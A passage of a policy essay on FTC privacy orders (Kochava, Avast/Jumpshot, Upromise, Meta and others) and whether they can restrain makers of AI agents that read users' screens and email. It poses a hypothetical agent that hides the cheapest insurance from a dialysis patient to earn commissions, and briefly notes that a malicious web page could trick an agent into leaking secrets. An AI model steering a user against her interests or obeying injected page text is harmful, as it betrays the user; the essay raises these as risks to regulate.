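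An agent's maker is well placed to use what it learns about users against them. Suppose a woman lets an agent on her phone use her location, and the maker notices that she visits a dialysis clinic three times a week. Selling that fact to an insurer would violate either order. Now suppose the maker keeps the fact and marks her as chronically ill. When she asks the agent to compare insurance policies, it leaves out the cheapest ones because those insurers pay the maker a commission only for healthy customers. She is worse off, and the maker has made money from her illness without selling or disclosing any data.

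This would violate X-Mode's terms, because she asked for a comparison of policies and it is hard to argue that this included using her illness against her. Under Kochava's terms, the maker has a good defence if she agreed to the use of her location. The FTC could still allege deception, particularly if the maker had described the comparison as impartial, but it would have to bring a new case about that description. A ban on the use would make it illegal in advance.

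In both orders, the special restrictions on sensitive data cover only location. Other clauses, such as the retention limits and the required privacy programme, also cover names, email addresses and persistent identifiers, but they don't ban particular uses. A ban on use copied from X-Mode's order would not apply if the same maker learned about the dialysis from an email or a web page. So to cover agents, the critics need more than a return to the 2024 wording.

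### What Avast paid and what Jumpshot was worth

A penalty deters a company if the chance of being caught times the cost of being caught exceeds the expected gain. Outsiders can rarely estimate that gain, but an outside investment in Jumpshot allows an estimate. In July 2019, the British information company Ascential agreed to pay $60.8 million for 35% of Jumpshot (*Strategic investment in Jumpshot Inc*, Ascential, 2019), which valued the whole business at about $174 million.

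The price reflected hopes for the future more than past profits. Jumpshot lost $4.6 million before tax in 2018. Its revenue in 2019 was $36 million, according to City A.M.'s *Avast to shut controversial data analytics division affecting hundreds of jobs* (2020). But a company deciding whether to sell its users' data also considers what it hopes to earn, so the valuation is probably the better measure of the temptation to sell.

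Avast paid the FTC $16.5 million, less than a tenth of that valuation. If a company had a 50% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to exceed $347 million, 21 times what Avast paid, to outweigh a gain of $174 million.

The penalty alone understates what a company risks, because a company that gets caught may also lose the business, as Avast did. Suppose *p* is the chance of being caught, *G* is the value of the business and *F* is the penalty. The company keeps *G* if it isn't caught and pays *F* if it is, so the penalty deters only if *p* × *F* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *G*, which means *p* must be greater than *G* / (*G* + *F*). With $174 million for *G* and $16.5 million for *F*, the chance of being caught would have to be above 91%.

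Avast also faced a Czech fine of about $16 million, expected to spend up to $25 million on closing Jumpshot, and bought back Ascential's stake for $73 million, about $12 million more than Ascential had paid. Adding the fine, the closing costs and the $12 million difference to its payment to the FTC gives roughly $70 million, and the necessary chance of being caught falls to 71%. I doubt many executives think the odds are that high.

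The fall in Avast's share price was probably a larger cost than any of these. City A.M. reported that the shares closed at 551p on the Friday before the press reports and stood at 395p on the day Avast announced it would close Jumpshot, a drop of 28%. Avast's adjusted earnings for 2019 were $483 million, and companies usually sell for several times their annual earnings. Shareholders therefore probably lost more that week than Jumpshot had ever been worth, although share prices can recover.

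On this evidence, journalists may have done more than the FTC to make selling browsing data expensive. Avast's chief executive, Ondrej Vlcek, said the company had decided on the closure before that week, so the FTC's investigation may have contributed to the decision. But reporters are unlikely to notice every such business, and they would find less to report if an agent's maker only profiled its own users.

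Avast's $16.5 million payment to the FTC was small for a company of its size. City A.M.'s *Avast forecasts revenue growth despite data sharing scandal* (2020) gives Avast's 2019 revenue as $873 million, so the payment was about one week's revenue. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in the accounts of Avast's parent company, Gen Digital, calls it a "non-material amount of monetary relief".

Kochava paid the FTC nothing. The agency had sued under Section 13(b), which has not allowed courts to order such payments since the *AMG* ruling. A private class action over the same conduct ended in November 2025 with changes to Kochava's business practices and no damages, although Proskauer notes that the plaintiffs kept their right to claim damages. Kochava still paid its lawyers for almost four years, but a company can avoid most of that cost by settling early.

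### Refunds in America and a fine in Prague

The FTC used Avast's money to compensate customers. It emailed notices to 3,690,813 people who had bought Avast's antivirus software between August 2014 and January 2020, and paid nearly $15.3 million to 103,152 people who had filed valid claims, fewer than 3% of those notified. The average payment was about $148, but it would have been about $4 if everyone notified had filed a valid claim.

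The notices went to people who had bought Avast's products, so users of its free products, which also supplied browsing data, apparently didn't get them. A similar scheme for AI agents would miss many of the people affected, since some agents are mostly free.

The Czech data protection authority could fine Avast for a first offence because European law does not require an earlier order. It fined the company 351 million crowns, or about €13.9 million, after finding that Avast had passed on users' browsing histories without a legal basis and had wrongly told them that the data were anonymous (EDPB, *Czech SA imposed fine of 13.9 million EUR*, 2024). The case covered only April to July 2019, while the FTC's covered more than five years.

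On 30 September 2025, Prague's municipal court upheld the finding that Avast broke the law but annulled the amount of the fine (Městský soud v Praze, 2025). The authority had said that the case affected about 100 million users. According to the full judgment, Městský soud v Praze's *Rozsudek*, the authority took this number from Jumpshot's advertising while accepting that Jumpshot also had other sources of data. Avast's employees counted about 54.6 million. The court sent the case back to the authority to reconsider the number of users and the amount of the fine.

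The dispute also affects how much Avast's American payment comes to per person. Spread over 100 million people, $16.5 million is about 16.5 cents each, and over 54.6 million it is about 30 cents. Both amounts are very small for records of someone's browsing.

The Czech case supports part of the critics' argument. A regulator that can fine first offenders doesn't have to wait for a company to break an order. The authority also based the fine on Avast's turnover, so the same method would produce a larger fine for a larger company. But the process wasn't faster, since the authority opened its case in February 2020 and the amount of the fine was still unsettled more than five years later. Avast may also face private claims in Europe, where the Dutch group CUIC is signing up residents of the Netherlands (*The Avast/AVG case*).

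### What the critics want instead

Nguyen, Moore and Frotman would start by having enforcers ask whether a product needs certain data at all, and ban collection where it doesn't. They also want restrictions on particular uses of data, to cover conduct that rules on collection and sale would miss. And they want lawmakers to re-examine exceptions for purposes such as "product improvements", which companies can stretch to cover profiling or targeted advertising. Those exceptions matter a great deal for agents because an AI company could describe almost any training on users' screens as product improvement.

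They think some of this can happen without Congress. State and local enforcers already have many of the necessary tools, they argue, and should use their own unfairness laws the way the FTC used federal law against Kochava. The IAPP article put more weight on a federal statute with substantive requirements and strong enforcement. Fines for first offences would follow naturally from its complaint that companies now escape them, and Congress has already allowed such fines for children's data.

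Some states have gone further than the FTC on sales. Proskauer reports that a handful have banned the sale of precise location data, with limited exceptions. Virginia did so in April 2026, and Connecticut followed. California is introducing a system that lets residents send one deletion request to every registered data broker. These laws apply to companies that have never been under an order, which addresses the whack-a-mole complaint. But a ban on selling location data wouldn't stop an agent's maker from using the data for its own purposes, and the deletion system covers only registered brokers.

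One objection is that broad bans would also block services people want. Someone who asks an agent to arrange transport to a dialysis clinic needs it to use sensitive location data, and a bank may need location records to detect fraud. X-Mode's order, the stricter of the two, allows for such cases. It lets the company use sensitive data for a service the person directly requested, with affirmative express consent, and keep some data for security and fraud prevention even after someone asks for deletion.

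Those exceptions fit a weather app better than they fit an agent. OpenAI's dots look for ways to help even when they have no task. If a dot notices a hospital appointment and offers to book a taxi, it is unclear whether the owner "directly requested" that service. A strict reading would forbid a feature that many owners chose the product for. A loose reading would count installing the agent as a request for whatever it does, which would permit almost anything.

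Limits on collection and retention raise the same difficulty. An agent can't know whether a page matters until it has read it, and a memory feature is useful because it keeps things whose purpose isn't yet clear. X-Mode's order also bars the company from making its own apps worse for people who refuse consent, unless an app technically needs the data. With an agent, that exception could apply so often that the rule would have little effect.

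The reply is much weaker against bans on particular uses. A law could forbid companies to set prices, choose adverts or rank insurance offers on the basis of illnesses their agents have learned about, and the agent could still book the taxi, remember the appointment and warn about a suspicious payment. Some people might miss adverts tailored to their health, but they would lose much more if their agent could not read their email. Such a law would be harder to enforce than a ban on sales, though, because a sale involves a contract, a payment and a buyer whom the FTC can question, while evidence of internal profiling may exist only on the company's own computers.

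## The case that an agent serving its user is not a data broker

Kochava got people's coordinates largely without their knowledge and sold them to customers those people didn't know. An agent, for example, reads a letter from a hospital because its user asked it to move an appointment. People who stress this difference argue that data brokers and agents have little in common beyond the type of data they handle, and that rules written for data brokers could cripple agents.

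Some restrictions that suit a data broker would stop an agent from doing its job. X-Mode's order requires the company to try to stop its customers from using location data to work out where someone lives. That is sensible for a broker, whose customer might be a stalker, but an agent that orders groceries has to know its user's address. Ferguson noted that a broker's data would still be valuable to advertisers if it were anonymised, but an assistant can't answer email from an anonymised inbox. When the FTC weighs injury against benefit, it could therefore judge an agent much more favourably than a broker, even if the agent holds more sensitive data than any broker does.

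### The exception for services that people request

The location orders already leave room for this argument. The FTC's order against Kochava, which the court entered on 25 June 2026, bans the company from disclosing sensitive location data, except when the data are "used to provide a service directly requested by the consumer". X-Mode's order has the same exception, which matters more because that order also bans use. To qualify for the exception, a company has to meet three conditions at once.

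First, the company must have a direct relationship with the consumer "related to" the sensitive location data. A broker that buys coordinates from a supplier has no such relationship. An agent's provider usually has one with its user. But if a friend writes to the user that she is staying at a women's shelter, the agent receives her location too, and the provider has no such relationship with her.

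The company also needs affirmative express consent. It must tell people which categories of information it will collect and for what purpose, and link to a description of who receives the data and to a simple way to withdraw consent. In software, the notice must be unavoidable. A provider could show this notice during setup, though one screen might not cover everything an agent will later read.

The last condition limits the purpose of the sale, which must be part of a service the person asked for. Consent alone is therefore not enough under the order, although the FTC's announcement of the settlement suggests it is by opening with a ban on selling sensitive location data without consent. Even with a direct relationship and valid consent, a provider can't sell an insurer the fact that someone visits a clinic if that person didn't ask for a service that includes the sale.

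This legal support is decent but narrow. The orders bind only the companies they name, and nothing in them suggests the FTC was thinking about AI agents. The exception in X-Mode's order makes most sense for the apps X-Mode ran itself. Even for those apps, X-Mode must remind users at least every three months that it is collecting their location and tell them how to turn collection off, so the FTC didn't treat one request as permanent permission. X-Mode doesn't have to send these reminders if the phone's operating system already does so or limits collection by infrequently used apps.

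Avast complicates this view. Its users had chosen its software, so it would have easily met the first condition, but none of them had asked it to sell their browsing data. The distinction between agents and brokers seems right while an agent carries out its user's task, but it doesn't automatically extend to everything else the provider does with what the agent saw.

### Trusting choice, competition and cost-benefit analysis

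People who accept the distinction disagree about what should restrain the provider instead. Some would rely mostly on the market. Christopher Mufarrige, director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, set out this approach in *Prepared Remarks for the National Advertising Division Annual Conference 2025*, speaking for himself and not the agency. He said that individuals and families know better than government which products suit them, and that the FTC should use Section 5 only where a company undermines consumers' choices or where empirical evidence shows that the injury outweighs the benefits.

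His view of consent is especially favourable to agents. He said that if people unambiguously agree to specific terms and the company sticks to them, there is by definition no privacy harm. He added that missing or unclear consent doesn't prove harm. His bureau was working on evidence of concrete financial injury but was open to broader harms in areas such as children's privacy, precise location at certain places, and intimate imagery. His examples did not include browsing history, which Khan had called intrinsically sensitive only a year and a half earlier.

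Mufarrige still promised to investigate companies that hide important facts about privacy or give notice in a way that prevents a meaningful choice. He also wanted enforcers to look for firms that use gaps or ambiguities in a contract to act against their customers' reasonable expectations. That could matter for agents, because no contract can list everything an agent will come across in someone's email.

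Competition is the weaker part of the argument. In the same speech, Mufarrige said that firms "have every incentive to compete on privacy terms". Six months later, in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026), he called privacy "often a secondary characteristic" that may not affect what people buy. Both statements can be true, since firms may compete on privacy only as much as customers care about it. But then competition does little to protect people who choose an agent for its price or abilities. Deception is also harder to prove when privacy is secondary, because a false promise breaks the law only if it matters to consumers. Mufarrige acknowledged that some products advertise privacy as a core feature, and a false promise about privacy in one of those would presumably still matter to consumers.

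He also cited a possible market failure that seems likely with agents. People may want more privacy and firms may be willing to supply it, but the firms can't convince anyone that they will keep their word. A user can't see what a provider does with a screenshot on its servers. At an FTC workshop in February 2026, a panellist pointed out that personalisation can also make people reluctant to switch to a service that doesn't know them as well. Someone whose agent has spent a year learning how they work may accept a worse privacy policy to avoid starting again.

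Federal policy on AI has followed the market approach fairly closely. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes a "dual approach" in which the FTC has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues false claims about them. By September 2025 the agency had dropped a planned rule on commercial surveillance that might have limited how long companies keep data. In January 2026 Mufarrige said there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" in the rules the agency was preparing, according to the National Law Review's *FTC Signals Pause on AI Regulation* (2026).

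### Why the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr

In 2024 an FTC order banned Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews with its AI writing tool. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan directed the agency to review its past orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The FTC set the Rytr order aside on 22 December 2025, with Rytr's agreement. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the agency's first action under that review.

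The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* rejects both legal theories in the original complaint, one of which was that Rytr had given other people the means to deceive. The FTC said that precedent supports this theory in at least three situations: when a company supplies deceptive marketing material, when its product is inherently deceptive, or when it knows or should know that a customer will use the product to break the law. Some of Rytr's users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint never alleged that anyone had published one.

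The FTC found that the complaint had not shown a likely injury under its other theory, unfairness. The complaint had also asserted, without evidence, that the review service had almost no legitimate use, though its own description of the service showed that people could use it to draft honest reviews.

A provider could cite this reasoning against a rule that restricts agents merely because wide access might lead to abuse. The FTC would have to identify a likely injury and weigh it against the benefits, and an agent has more obvious benefits than a review generator. But the case did not involve personal data, and the FTC, under the same chairman, approved the Kochava settlement less than five months later.

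The decision matters more for how long orders last. The FTC said it has broad discretion to reopen an order in the public interest, and that it needs no stronger reason to reopen an order than to issue one. Rytr's order had lasted a year. If the FTC put an AI browser company under a 20-year order, the company could ask a later commission to cancel the order as a burden on innovation.

### Treating the provider like a lawyer or a doctor

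Others accept that an agent should see almost everything and conclude that its provider should owe the user more than an ordinary seller does. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, developed the underlying idea before agents existed, in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). A fiduciary is someone the law requires to act in another person's interest. Doctors, for example, owe patients duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty because patients confide in them, depend on their expertise and can't easily check their work. Balkin argued that people depend on some online companies in much the same way, and that those companies should have similar but lighter duties. They could still earn money from data, but they could not invite people's trust and then use the data against them.

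The theory also has a constitutional purpose. American courts often treat the sharing of information as speech, so a general ban on passing on personal data might violate the First Amendment. But a lawyer who reveals a client's secrets usually can't escape punishment by pleading free speech. Balkin wanted courts to treat privacy rules for online companies like a lawyer's duty of confidentiality.

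Lina Khan and David Pozen attacked the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), before Khan led the FTC. They pointed out that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, and argued that a company can't also be loyal to its users if it makes its money by studying them and selling advertisers access to them. Balkin replied that directors' duties to shareholders have never required a company to break the law, so a new legal duty to users would take priority.

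Balkin's idea seems to fit agents better than the social networks and search engines people were discussing then. A social network mostly shows its users things, while an agent chooses an insurer or replies to an employer for them. A duty of loyalty would not let a provider hide the cheapest insurance from a dialysis patient to earn commissions. The market approach might permit this if the terms described it clearly and the patient agreed.

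In its proposed policy statement of July 2026, the FTC invokes something like loyalty by objecting to AI developers steering their models away from users' goals. But the agency is concerned with ideology. Its announcement describes companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological ends, and the proposal goes back to an executive order of December 2025, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026). Inferring a general duty that covers commissions and advertising would be a considerable stretch.

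Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has proposed borrowing a different protection from the same professions. A court hearing the New York Times's copyright case had ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. Altman responded in June 2025 that there should be something like "AI privilege", and that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor.

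A legal privilege stops a court or an opponent from forcing a lawyer to reveal what a client said. The duty of confidentiality stops the lawyer from volunteering it, and the duty of loyalty stops the lawyer from exploiting it. An AI privilege alone would protect users from the government and from people who sue them, which could be valuable to someone whose agent has read years of their email. But it would not limit what OpenAI did with that email, and if Congress drafted it broadly, a provider might even try to use it to keep records from the FTC. Users would also need providers to owe them duties of confidentiality and loyalty.

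### Keeping the data on the user's device

If the agent runs on the user's own computer and the data never leave it, the provider has no data to sell, train on or hand to a court. Avast could not have sold browsing data through Jumpshot if the data had stayed on its customers' computers. Keeping data on the device is more reliable than promising not to sell them, because a new owner or a drop in profits doesn't undo that design, although a software update could.

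OpenAI (2026) published several ideas of this kind from a privacy hackathon it held in Dublin in December 2025, without endorsing them. One team proposed a control layer on the user's device, between the agent and the data. The user would grant permission for a particular purpose, and the layer would block other requests or answer them with synthetic data. Another proposal, Ghost, would warn people what strangers could infer from a post before they publish it. Its designers call it an on-device agent, but it relies on a backend service and may send the text elsewhere for analysis, which suggests that keeping everything local is hard even for a product whose whole purpose is privacy.

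Chung and Badhe don't accept local processing as a sufficient safeguard. For example, someone who lets an assistant read their calendar has not decided whether it may combine an appointment with an email, store a conclusion about their health, and mention that conclusion in a message a month later. Every step before sending the message could happen without a cloud server. Chung and Badhe also argue that summaries and inferred facts deserve protection as private data in their own right, since an inference can reveal something that no single document stated.

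One assessment used a scale from 0 to 3 to score the public documents on Microsoft's Recall, Apple's and Google's systems for running models on a device, and Apple's private cloud. All four scored 1 both for limiting the data a task can use and for keeping information from different parts of a user's life separate. A score of 1 means roughly that the documents describe broad permissions or boundaries, but not controls specific to each task. The products may be better than their documentation, but a customer or regulator who relied on the documents would have little assurance on either point.

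Local processing also doesn't prevent disloyalty. The agent that hides cheap insurance from the dialysis patient could run entirely on her phone. It would need only her calendar and a list of which insurers pay commission, and no data about her would reach the provider until she bought a policy. A loyal agent on the same phone could still reveal her secrets if a malicious web page tricked it.

### Advertising, training and reading that nobody requested

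The more a provider uses what its agent reads for purposes other than helping the user, the weaker the claim that the agent differs from a data broker because the user asked for its help.

Advertising is the simplest example. Meta makes nearly all its money from advertising and offers Muse mostly for free. The best defence of that model is in Mufarrige's 2025 speech, which argues that free online services depend on data and cites an estimate that ten digital services are worth $1.29 trillion a year to American consumers. But that estimate is for the services, not the targeting, and his sources disagree widely about how much targeting adds. In one study, limits on targeting cut the effect of adverts on people's stated intention to buy by 65%, while another found that targeted adverts earned only 4% more than adverts matched to the page. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, a provider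 could show adverts next to its agent's answers without using the hospital letter to choose them, and lose very little money. In any case, a person who asks an agent to move an appointment has not requested adverts based on the illness, so the exception in the location orders would not cover giving the information to an advertiser.

Training is less clear-cut, because users benefit from better models. But the agent can move the appointment without the provider keeping the letter to train a later model. A lawyer also learns from every case but can't show one client's file to the next, and a model trained on that file might reproduce parts of it. According to Proskauer, Kochava agreed in a private class action that data collected by its code inside an app would serve only that app's developer. It also agreed to delete old data it had kept for its own benefit and to restrict the use of data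 for machine learning. A similar rule for agents would let the provider use the letter to help the patient but not to build its next product.

Background reading is the hardest case for this view, because the user hasn't asked for anything in particular. Reminders like X-Mode's could help, and so could a rule requiring the provider to discard any background data it doesn't use to help the user. But people may not know that the reading is going on. Jason Aten said he had never allowed Muse to monitor his notifications. Even if Meta is right that he must have opted in, consent he did not remember giving is a poor basis for saying that he directly requested the monitoring.

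## Did companies under order break the rules again?

All three views depend partly on whether an order changes the behavior of the company that receives it. Lawyers call this effect specific deterrence, as opposed to general deterrence, the effect on everyone else. If companies under order mostly comply, the FTC could put the first AI company that sells data from its users' screens under a 20-year order and expect at least that company to stop.

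The FTC accused Upromise, Google, Facebook and Twitter of breaking privacy orders, and each paid a penalty. It later accused Facebook, by then called Meta, of not fully complying with its second order. It also found that the owner of SpyFone, which sold apps for secretly monitoring other people's phones, had failed to comply with his order in most of the years since it was issued. The table covers only the best-known cases.

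| Company | Order and term | Later conduct, according to the FTC | Years until the FTC acted | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upromise | 2012, until at least the end of 2031 | Buried the disclosures for a new toolbar and filed outside reviews that did not evaluate it | 5 | $500,000 and checks on future toolbars |
| Google | 2011, 20 years | Placed tracking cookies in the Safari browser after telling users it would not | Less than 1 | $22.5 million |
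| Facebook | 2012, 20 years | Misled users about who could get their data | 7 | $5 billion and a stricter order |
| Meta (Facebook) | 2020, 20 years | Gaps in its privacy programme | 3 | None so far; the FTC's proposed changes are still in dispute |
| Twitter | 2011, 20 years | Used phone numbers and email addresses given for security to target adverts | 11 | $150 million and a stricter order |
| SpyFone | 2021, 20 years | Inadequate security programme and outside review | 1 | Warning letter |

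The years run from the order to the FTC's public complaint or settlement, except SpyFone's, which run to a letter from FTC staff.

To get a penalty, the FTC usually refers the case to the Justice Department, which sues in federal court. The government has to prove only that the company broke a term of its order, not that the conduct injured anyone.

### Upromise's second toolbar

Upromise is the closest precedent for a full-access agent because its product tracked what people did in their browsers. The company gave people cash back on purchases to help them save for college. Its first toolbar, TurboSaver, highlighted partner shops in search results. From 2005 to January 2010, a feature called Personalized Offers also collected data from people's computers, including usernames, passwords and credit card information, according to National Law Review's *More Broken Privacy Promises from Upromise*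 (2017). Hunton Privacy Blog (2017) reports that the toolbar sent card and Social Security numbers over the internet unencrypted.

The 2012 order made Upromise delete the data and tell the affected users. It also covered any future "targeting tool", meaning software on someone's computer or phone that records or transmits "information about any activity occurring on that computer" involving websites, services, applications or forms. Before anyone installed such a tool, Upromise had to disclose everything it would collect, on a separate screen from the licence agreement and privacy policy, and then get express consent. The disclosure had to state if the tool could read web-based email, online accounts, application forms or health information.

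That definition would fit ChatGPT's Chrome extension well. It would fit a standalone AI browser less well, because the definition excludes people's interactions with the company's own applications. The browser's maker could argue that everything someone does in it is such an interaction. The FTC would need to drop that exclusion from an order against an AI company.

In March 2013, a year after the order, Upromise began distributing a second toolbar, RewardU. It recorded people's online activity and search queries in the background, and users couldn't discover how much it collected without special software or technical expertise. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Civil Penalty, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2017), Yahoo provided the toolbar's search function and paid commissions to Rakuten, which had built the toolbar, and Rakuten passed part of the money to Upromise.

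People had to click a link or scroll down two full screens, to the second paragraph of the second footnote, to learn what RewardU collected. The relevant text was 633 words long and, for most of the period, light grey on white. People who installed the toolbar then ticked a box accepting a licence agreement and privacy policy, but the screen didn't make clear which ones. From 2013 to 2015 the licence agreement was Rakuten's, and it incorporated two more privacy policies. Upromise said it might use search queries to provide search results, but under one of Rakuten's policies they might be used to build marketing profiles.

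The order also required outside reviews of any such toolbar. In November 2013 Upromise gave the FTC a 133-page report that mentioned RewardU once and named the wrong contractor. So the FTC had a document showing the problem more than three years before the government sued in March 2017. By then Upromise had stopped distributing the toolbar.

Upromise neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Civil Penalty Judgment* (2017). The maximum penalty was $40,654 per violation, and the government could count each inadequate disclosure as a separate violation. The $500,000 payment equalled the maximum for about twelve inadequate disclosures.

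The 2012 order appears to have had some effect. The FTC did not accuse Upromise of using RewardU to take passwords or send card numbers unencrypted, and the company did write a disclosure, though few people would have found it. The order also made the second case easier to bring. Under Section 5 alone, the FTC would have had to argue that a page containing the disclosure still misled reasonable consumers, but because the order defined "clearly and prominently", the FTC could point to the small type and poor contrast.

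The 2017 settlement moved some checks to before a product's release. If Upromise offers another toolbar that needs these disclosures, an independent specialist in website design must first certify that the disclosures and consent screens comply. The FTC must also approve the scope of any outside review in advance. The lawsuit also extended the 2012 order to March 2037, because that order ends 20 years after the latest complaint alleging a violation.

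Certification before release would suit agents because a maker can give an agent a new kind of access in an update. But it would delay those updates, and an AI company that releases features every few weeks would presumably resist this much harder than Upromise did.

### Google, Twitter and how long misconduct stays hidden

Google's 2011 order followed its launch of Buzz, a social network built into Gmail. The order barred Google from misrepresenting how it handled people's information. Meanwhile, Google was telling users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would block its advertising cookies, but it was using a workaround to place them anyway. Jonathan Mayer, a researcher at Stanford, exposed the workaround in February 2012. By August, Google had agreed to pay $22.5 million, though it denied breaking the order.

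The tracking started before the order became final in October 2011, so the case is better evidence that Google failed to check its existing practices than that it decided to break the rules again. The FTC acted quickly once Mayer published his findings.

The FTC placed Twitter under order in 2011 after hackers gained control of its systems. The FTC later alleged that from May 2013 to September 2019, Twitter asked people for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, and also used them to target adverts. More than 140 million people provided them. Twitter itself disclosed the practice in October 2019 and agreed to pay $150 million in May 2022.

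Part of the difference is probably that Google placed its cookies on people's computers, where Mayer could find them, while Twitter matched phone numbers to advertisers' lists on its own servers, where outsiders could not see the matching. If an agent sends page text to its maker, a researcher may be able to see the text leave the computer, but not whether the maker later uses it to train a model or choose adverts.

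Twitter also provides the best example of an order restraining a company. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, and that December he told staff to give an outside writer full access to its systems. According to a letter that Lina Khan sent to Congress in February 2024, security employees worried that this could violate the order and intervened. The outsiders worked through Twitter's employees instead of getting direct access. Nobody would have counted this as an enforcement success if Congress hadn't been asking about the FTC's investigation of Twitter. Orders may prevent other violations without the public hearing about it, but in this case prevention depended on employees who knew the rules and were willing to obstruct the owner.

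### Meta's dispute over its second order

Facebook's first order, in 2012, settled charges that it had told people they could keep information private and then allowed others to see it. In 2019 the FTC made a similar allegation, that Facebook had let outside developers obtain users' data, including data that reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The FTC also alleged that Facebook, like Twitter, had used phone numbers collected for security to target adverts. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, and a federal court approved the settlement in April 2020, according to an FTC explainer. The new order added privacy oversight and an independent assessor.

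In May 2023 the FTC said this order wasn't working well enough either. The assessor had found "several gaps and weaknesses" in Meta's privacy programme, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. The FTC also alleged that coding errors in Messenger Kids had let children communicate with people their parents hadn't approved. Those errors occurred between 2017 and 2019, before the 2020 order, so the accusation that Meta broke that order rests mainly on the gaps in its privacy programme.

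The FTC proposed to rewrite the order rather than ask for another penalty. Meta would no longer be able to use minors' data to target adverts or in its algorithms. It also couldn't launch new products until an assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no weaknesses. Upromise needs a similar certification before it releases another toolbar, but the condition on Meta would affect its whole business.

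Meta denies that it fell short. It says in the headings of its 847-page factual response to the FTC's findings that its programme "more than satisfies" the order (Meta, 2024). Redactions cover nearly everything except the headings in the opening part of the public version, so outsiders can't weigh the defence against the FTC's allegations. Meta's lawyer argued at a hearing in November 2024 that the FTC could not change the order in this way even if every allegation were true (FTC, 2024).

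The courts have spent years on that question:

- In March 2024 a federal appeals court refused to pause the FTC's proceeding. It found that none of Meta's five constitutional arguments was likely to succeed, as Mehrotra (2024) reported.
- In January 2025 the FTC decided that it did have the power to modify consent orders.
- In May 2025 the appeals court ruled that Timothy Kelly, the judge who had approved the $5 billion settlement, could hear Meta's objections. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025) described the court-approved settlement as "essentially a contract".
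- In April 2026 the US government asked Kelly to reject Meta's renewed attempt to stop the proceeding. It argued that Meta had negotiated the settlement knowing that the law lets the FTC modify its own orders, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026).
- In November 2026 Meta's lawyer told Kelly that his court, and not the FTC, had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

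Three and a half years after the FTC proposed the new restrictions, the parties are still arguing about who may impose them. AI companies are adding uses of activity data in much less time than that. If an FTC order only requires an AI company to disclose its practices honestly, and the FTC later concludes that it should have banned training on what people's screens show, it may not be able to add the ban quickly.

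Meta's position has some merit. The law firm Kelley Drye notes in *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data* that the 2020 order itself modified the 2012 order. A company that settles a case presumably expects to know what it has agreed to. Even Alvaro Bedoya, a commissioner who voted to start the proceeding, questioned whether the ban on using minors' data was closely enough related to the earlier violations. But a 20-year order that nobody can update would be a poor way to govern a company whose products change every year.

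State governments have obtained much more money over Cambridge Analytica. In August 2026, 48 states settled with Meta for $18 billion. New Mexico went to trial instead, and in September a jury found that the company had wilfully lied 26 times, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The statements were about privacy, hate speech, misinformation and Facebook's investigation of outside app developers after the scandal. Facebook must have made those about the investigation after the scandal broke in 2018, when it had been under the FTC's first order for more than five years.

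On 21 October a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico a $25 billion penalty. Meta argues that the state never proved that the statements harmed anyone there, and it was expected to appeal (ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026)). An appeal court could reduce the amount or overturn the verdict. The jury's finding still followed a trial, so it is stronger evidence than a settlement in which the company admits nothing. But the case concerned state law, so the jury did not decide whether Facebook had broken the FTC's order.

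MediaPost's *Meta Fined $25B Over Privacy, Content Moderation* (2026) quotes Judge Francis Mathew as writing that the wrongdoing "goes to the heart of Facebook's core business practices". That may help explain why Facebook kept getting into trouble. Avast could close Jumpshot and keep selling antivirus software, but Facebook couldn't stop using personal data for advertising without giving up most of its revenue. By the same reasoning, an order would probably work better on an AI company funded by subscriptions than on one that gives its agent away and earns money from what the agent sees.

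### The ban on SpyFone's owner

SpyFone's apps let buyers secretly read another person's messages, web history and location. In 2018 an intruder broke into its server and accessed data about roughly 2,200 people. Three years later the FTC banned Support King, the company behind SpyFone, and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from selling any surveillance product. It was the agency's first such ban in a case against "stalkerware", its term for these apps (FTC, 2021). The order also required a security programme and outside reviews at any business Zuckerman controlled that collected personal information online. It named him personally, so closing the company didn't free him from it.

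A year after the ban, TechCrunch's *Support King, banned by FTC, linked to new stalkerware operation* connected Support King to a similar app called SpyTrac. Techdirt's *Stalkerware Banned By The FTC Is Still Doing Plenty Of Stalking* reported that the developers managing SpyTrac worked for both Support King and a group called Aztec Labs. Security researchers Vangelis Stykas and Felipe Solferini found further links by taking the apps apart and mapping their servers. Zuckerman told TechCrunch that Support King had deleted all data connected with SpyFone's customers from its servers, as the order required. SpyTrac's website went offline shortly after TechCrunch contacted him.

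In June 2025 Zuckerman asked the FTC to cancel the order or exempt his new businesses from its compliance requirements. He said compliance cost him more than $100,000 a year, and swore that his businesses had no connection to data collection. The FTC pointed out that the two claims couldn't both be true, because a business that collects no personal information has few obligations under the order. About 21 of the 27 public comments opposed his request. Zuckerman wrote one of the six in favour himself, and close friends wrote two others.

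The FTC refused the request in December 2025 and said in its decision that Zuckerman had failed to comply in three of the previous four years. In March 2023, FTC staff had warned him by letter that his security programme was inadequate and that his first outside reviewer had relied on mere attestations. He then improved the programme under the agency's supervision, and by February 2024 a second reviewer considered it adequate, with two areas still to improve. The letter and supervision seem to have led to some improvement without a fine, but the FTC still mentioned unresolved compliance issues almost two years later.

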